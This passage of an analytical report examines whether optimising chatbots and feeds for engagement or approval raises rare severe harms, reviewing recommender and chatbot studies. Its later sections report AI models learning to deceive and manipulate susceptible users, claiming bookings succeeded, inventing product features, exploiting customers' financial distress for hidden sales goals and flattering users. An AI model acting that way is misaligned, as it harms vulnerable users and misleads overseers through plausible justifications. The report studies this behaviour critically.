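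*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. The participants thought that early and later effects seldom point in opposite directions, but many doubted that the assumptions behind surrogates estimated from historical data hold on their platforms. They also said that the short-run version of a metric can be a poor guide to the long run for infrequent, one-time events, such as travel bookings. The paper notes that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change under test would be to the model or its instructions.

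Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. A company could include the share of dangerous replies, which would probably have exposed the flattering version. But it would also need to know how many deaths a given share of dangerous replies leads to, and no historical data show this.

### Impatient Bandits

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Spotify that makes progress on delay when such historical data exist. The goal was to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. The reward was the number of days a user listened to a show in the 60 days after first trying it. Waiting 60 days made the system slow to judge new shows. Checking whether the user came back on the second day was faster, but it was a poor guide to the 60-day total.

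The method uses each day's data as it arrives. It uses the complete records of older shows to learn the average listening pattern and how strongly each day's listening correlates with every other day's. When a new show has ten days of data, a statistical filter updates the estimates for all 60 days and their uncertainty. The system then recommends each show with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. With more data, it gradually drops the weaker shows without discarding a promising one too early.

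Early data help more when they are more informative about the final reward. The researchers proved a limit on regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best show. Using early data multiplies this limit by e^−V, where V measures how informative the data are. If early and final results are perfectly correlated, the method does as well as it would with no delay. If they are unrelated, V is zero and the early data don't help.

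In an A/B test, the control group got recommendations from a model that waited the full 60 days before learning from a listener. Using the early data raised days of listening per recommendation by over 50% for recently released shows and 7% across all shows. Spotify now uses the approach for hundreds of millions of listeners.

To apply this method to suicide, a company would have to learn how early behaviour relates to later deaths across many versions of a chatbot. The Spotify team learned its correlations from 200 shows, and when simulations replaced them with uninformative starting assumptions, the method did about as badly as waiting. Detecting a 20% rise in suicides requires about 4.3 million users per version, so if a company needed 200 versions, it would have to follow some 860 million people for a year. The correlations would also be useful only if they held for the next version,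 which may be dangerous in a new way.

Common delayed outcomes are statistically much easier to trace to a reply. A company could probably use a similar method to learn within days which study plans people still follow after two months, and a chatbot trained on that information would be better than one trained on thumbs-up ratings alone.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making that guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this by simulating the user's decision and its result, then showing the rater the result before asking for a rating.

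They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a user had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose one of three products or none. The chatbot knew the products' features, but the user had to ask. A product that did not meet the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. A larger language model played the user and rated the conversations. When the team trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the user's actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that products had 8K resolution when they did not.

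Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two of the trained chatbots.

| Result in Liang and colleagues | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

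An engagement signal collected right after the chat would have slightly favoured the worse chatbot. The study therefore supports the view that immediate approval can poorly predict later benefit, at least when users can't check what they are told.

With this method, the horizon does extend beyond the conversation, to the decision and its result. The method could also supply some of the missing feedback, since a rater can judge a simulated conversation that ends in a suicide. The simulated result does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

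The outcomes in this study were simple, however. A table of product features determined whether the purchase was a success, and buyers showed regret by returning the item, which easily reversed the purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where causes unfold over many stages. Rare outcomes would also hardly ever appear. With 10,000 training examples per task, an outcome with a probability of 1 in a million would appear in about one training set in a hundred.

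### Training on whole conversations

Other methods extend the horizon to the end of the conversation. In multi-turn preference training, raters compare two complete conversations instead of two replies. CollabLLM, a 2025 method from researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, uses a language model to play the user for the next few turns and rewards a reply based on how the whole conversation goes. This can teach a chatbot to ask a clarifying question, which is a nuisance at first but helps later. These methods still don't account for harm that happens after the user closes the app.

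Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) combine feedback from several time scales in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*. Their method first uses plentiful quick feedback to train a family of reasonable chatbots that differ, for example, in how they balance helpfulness and harmlessness. It then uses the scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them. In a numerical example with 50 adjustable quantities, quick feedback could determine 49, and the method needed about 98% less long-term data.

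In one experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, a language model played users such as a child or an expert over five turns, and another model judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Optimising each reply separately gave worse conversations, because some replies that were acceptable by themselves became harmful over the five turns. A second experiment simulated a service that suggested cuisines, with 1,500 simulated users for training. It included a weekly return rate, which nominally extended beyond the conversation, but the researchers calculated that rate from a formula based on how relevant and varied the suggestions were. They name the lack of public real-world data as a limitation. Their method needs less data because it has fewer quantities to learn, but a company must still observe just as many users before a rare harm occurs at all.

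Developers could in principle use simulated users to generate as many rare catastrophes as they liked without hurting anyone, and language models can write a convincing account of someone in crisis. But training would depend on how often the simulated users come to harm after one reply rather than another, and data on real users are too sparse to estimate this. If clinicians estimate it instead, the simulation can still teach the chatbot to avoid replies they consider dangerous. The extra weight given to these harms in training would then come from the clinicians' judgement, and little of it from measuring users for longer.

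## What recommender systems show about longer horizons and other signals

Social media and video companies had to decide what to measure more than a decade before chatbots became popular. Their recommender systems predict how likely a user is to click on, like, share or keep watching each item. They add up these predictions, using weights the company chooses, and put the items with the highest totals at the top of the feed. Companies have tried to correct the faults of this method by measuring behaviour over months instead of days, and by adding information other than engagement, such as survey answers.

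Ranking by predicted engagement is hard to beat at bringing people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, several universities and a research institute. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and returned less often. When Facebook and Instagram tried this in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

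### Longer tests at Google and Pinterest

One well-documented early attempt to measure longer-term effects involved the ads on Google's search page. Showing more ads may raise revenue during a short A/B test, but people who see many poor ads gradually stop paying attention to them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to separate this slow change from the immediate effect. One group of users got a new version for about three months while another kept the old one, and then both groups got the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked on ads had to come from their earlier experience.

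To get results sooner, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random sample of users each day and compared them with people who had used it all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, so the comparison showed how much the long-term users' habits had changed.

Ads that were relevant and led to good websites made people more willing to click on later ads, according to Hohnhold and O'Brien's conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015). This longer test led Google to change its ad auction to take the effect into account and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years. The team reported that this was good for both users and the business.

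Other products may give a company less reason to do so. In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads participants would have seen on Facebook, and the time participants spent there rose by only 6%. Google measured clicks on ads and this experiment measured time, so the results don't conflict. But the Facebook result shows that people may put up with a lot of nuisance without using a product much less.

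Pinterest, where people collect images and links called Pins, has worked directly on retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes training Pinterest's ranking system to favour Pins that users would save and then look at again, mostly within a week. In a two-month test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%. If daily visits rose by the same proportion in the earlier 28-day example, from 40% to 40.04%, the gain would offset the points lost from up to 400 deaths per million users.

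Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched for early behaviour that predicts lasting use. They looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and exploring related ones predicted this change. Light browsing across many topics no longer predicted it once the researchers accounted for how much each person had seen.

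The team also penalised Pins that users opened and left within a second. Average results on the home feed improved, but over a longer measurement period, engagement and retention worsened among less regular users. A half-second threshold worked better for them. With separate thresholds for the two groups, sessions with at least one action, such as a save or a search, rose by 0.16%, and the trends in active users were positive for both.

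Pinterest caught this problem because it already sorted users by how active they were, the affected group was large, and the damage appeared in a measure it was watching. None of these conditions would hold if a few people suffered serious harm while using the site more. Pinterest still measured success by sessions, time spent and active users. The longer period improved its estimate of whether people would return but added no information about how their lives were going.

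### Why return visits can mislead

A company that only wants its users to be happy can still misread their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to visit the platform, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item there is a chance q that the user still wants more. While they do, an item is worth v on average, compared with W for whatever else they could do in that time. There is also a chance p that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves straight on to the next one, even if the reflective side has had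 enough. On average,

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average and gains half a point from each. Increasing only the impulsive appeal of the items has the following effect:

| Chance that impulse leads to the next item | Average session length | Net benefit to the user |
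|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 50% | 11 items | 4 |
| 80% | 14 items | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 items | 0 |

Above 83.3%, a visit does more harm than good, so the user quits the platform. The longest sessions therefore come just before the user quits, when the platform is worth nothing to them. If the company had instead made the items interesting for longer, a session of 14 items would have been worth 7 points. The company can't tell from session length alone whether the user gained 7 points or 1.

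In this model, people keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything, so retention does not distinguish between 7 points and 1 either. Retention does eventually fall if the product becomes worse than nothing. That supports OpenAI's view that return visits contain some information about usefulness, but being better than nothing is a low standard.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them. That is reasonable for wasted evenings, which people experience repeatedly, but much less so for a harm that happens once, to a few people, and that most users have never heard of. Users who don't know about the risk would leave it out of even the most careful decision about whether to return.

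Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing how much people use a product from how much it benefits them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' self-reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% agreed the break had been good for them. Nine weeks after the experiment, only 5% still had their accounts deactivated.

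This doesn't prove that the others were wrong to return. They used the Facebook app less than before, and even after the break they wanted a fairly large payment to stay away longer. Allcott and colleagues leave open which better reflects people's welfare, their answers about their well-being or the payments they demand. A company that looked only at reactivated accounts would miss this uncertainty.

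### Quality scores and surveys

Most of the platforms at the workshop also ranked items by quality. A quality score might come from paid raters, a model trained on their judgements, or a simple rule about spam. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these scores from item surveys, which ask a sample of users, for example, whether a particular post or video was worth their time.

Quality scores can increase engagement in the long run. Facebook removed several of these scores, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

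In both cases, a short test would have favoured the worse feed. This is good evidence for measuring over a longer period, at least when a fault repeatedly irritates many people.

Surveys can reveal dissatisfaction that doesn't show in people's behaviour, but few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can improve a feed on average over billions of items, but they are nearly useless for judging how one person will react to one video.

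Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was related to long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Companies may choose survey questions because they are related to retention. If so, a question about an experience that drives people away would be more likely to influence the feed than one about an experience that harms people who keep using the platform.

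*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a conflict between survey answers and return visits at Facebook in 2020. The company asked users whether certain posts were good or bad for the world, and posts with large audiences were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict that rating and demoted the posts it flagged. This reduced the amount of objectionable material people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often.

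According to an internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying a different approach, though a spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

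The case shows that it matters whether a company uses a signal to build a system, to judge it, or both. The survey had substantial weight in the first experimental ranking, but the company still judged that ranking partly by sessions. A chatbot developer could likewise add a safety reward during training and then weaken it after an A/B test showed fewer return visits.

### Rankings that researchers tested from outside

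Independent researchers have compared engagement rankings with what users say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

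Overall, people rated the tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set, and the people who wrote them seemed much angrier.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Choosing tweets this way may therefore also reduce users' exposure to opposing views.

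The largest outside test so far also measured later effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Participants kept the usual ranking or got one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

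Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These effects on time were small and not all bad for the platforms, unlike in Facebook's first "bad for the world" experiment. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a change by the platforms themselves might have larger effects.

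Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. The worse experiences came mainly from the added news and from a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. A signal chosen to improve one outcome can make another slightly worse, and the researchers would have missed this if they had measured only hostility.

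The trial was far too small to show an effect on deaths, because we would expect only about 0.5 suicides among 9,386 people in six months.

### The sleep-reminder campaign

A safeguard can also change the data a recommender system learns from. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the results for 100,000 users in the campaign group and 100,000 in the control group.

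Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the ranking score of the reminder videos for the campaign group until each user received one. About 18% of that group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues propose that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. These users rarely saw such videos, so they gave the system little reason to change its estimate of their interest. The reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity entertainment. The effect continued for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the reminders, so the reminders themselves can hardly explain it.

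The platform had changed what it showed people but not what its algorithm maximised. Its system counted interest in a reminder to sleep as interest in videos. Similarly, a chatbot might warmly suggest taking a break, and users might thank it and keep talking. If the developer rewarded replies after which people kept talking, training would favour the suggestion for prolonging conversations, even though it was meant to get people to pause.

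### Severe harm to a few users

Platforms have had some success with surveys that ask about specific bad experiences. Meta's TRIPS survey programme asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, harassment, impersonation or other problems in the past seven days. In one 2020 test, recent changes to Instagram had not made bullying less common, but users who experienced it described it as less severe, a difference that engagement signals don't record.

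General questions about well-being are far less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move well-being and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being did not change measurably.

A small average effect may hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a new ranking lowers the well-being of 1% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, and the company would need about 630,000 survey answers per group to detect that reliably. If it knew in advance which users were in the 1%, it would need answers from only about 63 of them per group.

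This is a strong argument for studying vulnerable groups separately. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to many people but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. They also cite work at YouTube on reducing unhealthy content for the 5% of users who saw most of it, rather than the average user. But a company may not know who is vulnerable, and the people worst affected may not answer surveys.

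The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, shows how such harm can appear in engagement data. She died in November 2017, and at the 2022 inquest the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, of which about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression.

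Each of those 2,100 actions was a positive engagement signal. Walker found that algorithms had shown her some material she had not asked for. The inquest could not establish how many other young people had similar feeds and survived, or whether she would have lived without that material. But no measure based on likes, saves or return visits would have shown that the product was failing her, and measuring for longer would mostly have added more positive signals.

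American juries began deciding cases about the design of these products in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The claimant, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. In June, the judge let the $6 million verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

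Meta appealed the verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The appeals may change the outcome of this case, and the verdict is not evidence of how common such harm is.

If the jury was right, the injury accompanied heavy use, which counts as success under an engagement measure. Damages can give a company a reason to prevent harm that its own measures reward. But they come late: this claimant used the platforms as a child and was an adult before a jury heard her case.

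### From feeds to chatbots

Chatbot companies could adopt several of these methods. They could use Google's design, in which both groups end up with the same version, to test whether months with a flattering chatbot had made people more dependent on it or less willing to consult others. Facebook's two-year comparison would be harder to copy because developers often replace a chatbot version within months. A company could still withhold one change from a random group through several versions, provided it had no reason to think that doing so endangered them.

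Surveys may work better for chatbots than for feeds, because chatbot users already write whole sentences. Most platforms at the workshop found that at most a few percent of users used the controls for adjusting their feed, and some participants doubted that people would write whole sentences to an assistant instead. A chatbot could ask someone a month later whether they took the job it had recommended and how it was going. These follow-ups would help measure common outcomes, but they would still miss people who had died or stopped using the product.

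Chatbot developers also have more control than feed developers over the effect described in the sleep-reminder study. A feed may update its model of a user continuously, while developers usually train a language model in separate rounds and choose the data for each. They can leave out reactions to safety messages or label them differently, but they have to remember to do so. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may still adapt to a user between rounds.

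More basically, a feed selects from existing items, whereas a chatbot composes its replies. Millions of people may watch the same video, so a platform can have it rated once and use the score for everyone. It can also check whether people with different views approve of the video, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a useful sign of quality. Usually only one person sees a chatbot reply, and its meaning often depends on the long conversation before it. The reward model therefore has to score new replies in context, and it will make mistakes in situations its raters never saw.

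Because a chatbot composes its replies, optimisation can also change more of what the user sees. A feed can offer a lonely person only videos that someone has made, while training can adjust a chatbot's warmth, flattery and persistence in whatever way raises the reward. This flexibility can also help developers correct harmful behaviour. A platform has to find and demote harmful items as they appear, but a developer who recognises a harmful habit in a chatbot can try to train it out of all future replies at once.

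Another advantage of chatbots is that users often tell them what they are about to do, though some people in danger tell nobody. A platform can see that a teenager watches videos about self-harm, but the teenager may be in danger, recovering or doing schoolwork. A chatbot user may write that they have stopped taking their medication or will transfer their savings tomorrow. The difference is one of degree, because social media companies also hold searches and private messages.

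When users do state a plan, the company has relevant information before the irreversible step, without waiting for a rating or a return visit. It can use that information to choose a safer reply or to train the next version. The company can't do either with an engagement signal alone, because the signal counts the message about the savings as one more turn in the conversation.

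## Whether optimising for approval raises the risk to susceptible users

A training signal can give a harm no weight without making it more common. If training on thumbs-up ratings only taught a chatbot to write clearer recipes, there would be no reason to expect more suicides among its users. The fifth premise is the stronger claim that training on user reactions can raise the risk for some people, even while the average user is more satisfied.

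The effect of optimising for approval on the risk to susceptible users depends on whether the more dangerous replies to a given message tend to get more approval. Suppose a chatbot gives distressed users a flattering reply half the time and a frank one the other half. The flattering reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them and the frank one from 50%, but users' suicide risk over the next year is 20 per 100,000 after the flattering reply and 10 after the frank one. If training maximises average approval minus β times the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(approval/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, the flattering reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the frank one. Its share rises from 50% to 73%, and the average risk rises from 15 to 17.3 per 100,000.

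If users preferred the frank reply by the same margin, the same training would lower the risk to 12.7. For light training, the general rule is

change in average harm ≈ Cov(approval, harm) / β,

where Cov is the covariance across the original chatbot's possible replies to one message. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot safer or more dangerous, and the rarity of the harm does not determine which.

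### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a chatbot learns if some users approve of harmful replies. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model supplied their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that can learn from single ratings, then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model went on to the next round.

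The team built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
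| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hearing a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. In background notes, they described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the notes did not show who was gullible.

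A chatbot can gain approval by giving harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total and approve of sound advice 50% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time, while other users approve of them 70% and 20% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice gets 69.6% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 21.4%. Giving harmful encouragement only to susceptible users, and sound advice to the rest, gets 70.4%. This targeted version would win an A/B test on approval against sound advice for everyone, although 98% of users would see no difference.

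Susceptible users are also common enough for a model to learn from. If they make up 2% of users, a million rated replies contain about 20,000 from them. By the earlier estimate, only about four of those million would come in the two weeks before a user's suicide. A model can therefore learn a good deal from the data about pleasing susceptible users, but almost nothing about the few who later die by suicide.

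Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. A model that behaves badly only in response to certain cues will pass a test that doesn't include those cues.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced harmful behaviour only a little while improving the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. In the therapy setting, it still learned harmful behaviour from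 borderline conversations that the filter missed.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A company that relied on such reasoning to detect harmful advice could be wrongly reassured.

This experiment shows that training can produce targeted harm, but not how often real users reward it. The researchers chose the feedback themselves, and they call the feedback about trying something harmful unrealistic. Except when testing countermeasures, they rewarded only approval, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine it with other rewards. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so larger models do not obviously avoid the problem. Training became unstable when extended to conversations of up to ten turns, and the harm did not noticeably increase.

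Other training results are similar but less dramatic. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings taught a chatbot to invent product features. Meta's experiment with training on heart reactions from real users slightly increased safety violations, despite a separate safety reward. OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 also fits the pattern, but the company had changed several things at once.

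Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, examined a related behaviour in 15 models, some of them recent. They gave customer-service assistants a hidden sales goal and had simulated customers mention a difficulty. One customer asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and said money was extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

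Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. Across the nine open models, an openly stated goal made assistants use the customer's financial situation as leverage more often. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it was not, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. But assistants exploited a lack of knowledge less often than they exploited knowledge, and one model, GPT-6.1-sol, followed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

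These assistants were following an instruction, so this does not replicate the training experiment. It does make one of that experiment's assumptions more plausible, that ordinary models can recognise a disclosed weakness and use it. It is still uncertain whether real approval would train them to do so.

### What users of Claude approved of

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations provides evidence about approval from real users. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

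Moderate or severe potential was concentrated in conversations about personal matters, appearing in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were more vulnerable. Where the concern was users' beliefs, Claude usually endorsed what the user already thought and rarely made anything up. Users often asked for this endorsement, returning with new evidence of a plot or a divine calling, and most of these conversations escalated.

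Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Ratings stayed high where users had adopted a false belief but fell where they regretted an action.

This difference determines which mistakes feedback can correct. Suppose 70% of raters give sound advice a thumbs-up, while bad advice gets one from 80% of those who haven't noticed the harm and 20% of those who have. The bad advice then scores higher unless at least one in six of its raters have noticed. A clumsy message to a former partner may backfire within the hour, and enough users might return to complain. Someone who has become convinced that their family is plotting against them may never see a reason to complain, and will keep giving positive ratings. Once a user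 has done something they cannot undo, a later complaint can protect only other users.

The ratings are still weak evidence about what training would do. Each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who want validation may give higher ratings whatever the reply. Training depends on the covariance across alternative replies to the same message, but these figures compare different conversations.

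A second experiment by the same team comes closer to testing this and gives a different result. The team wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. A standard preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, then chose the best reply from samples of increasing size. Choosing from a larger sample optimises more strongly for the model's score. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and the share of disempowering replies changed little as the samples grew.

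For rewards of this kind, the result counts against the fifth premise. It doesn't show that training on raw thumbs-up data is safe, because the preference model was also trained to reward honesty and harmlessness. The researchers' automatic grader was also noisy, which tends to hide a real association. Still, the experiment suggests that training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more disempowering, and that a standard preference model won't remove disempowering behaviour that is already there.

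### Sycophantic advice in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of a reply from differences between users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers and found that the chatbots endorsed the user's actions 49% more often on average. In a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time.

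In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments on people, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After eight exchanges, participants with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the critical one rated themselves, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions was 13% higher.

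A company that trained on those ratings would favour the chatbot that made reconciliation less likely. It is harder to say whether that left people worse off, since some of them may have been in the right. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to spare participants distress, and measured what people intended to do, not whether friendships ended.

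The experiment had no neutral chatbot either, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than users of the neutral one. This weakens the case that flattery alone damages relationships. However, Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as mild endorsement, which would make the two conditions more alike than they appear.

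Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Users found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better understood by it and were more inclined to act on its advice. But their satisfaction with real-life social contact was slightly lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent no less time with other people.

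In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to keep using. They mainly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging version more often cited its objectivity. A majority therefore preferred sycophancy even when criticism wasn't the only alternative, although nearly half chose another version.

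### Longer trials of wellbeing

A month of use gives people more chance to discover whether a pleasant chatbot is good for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that were more or less friendly and emotionally expressive. They created these versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

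In the first session, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Users never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and after four weeks the researchers detected no benefit to emotional or social health. An early rating would therefore have overstated how much people liked these versions later.

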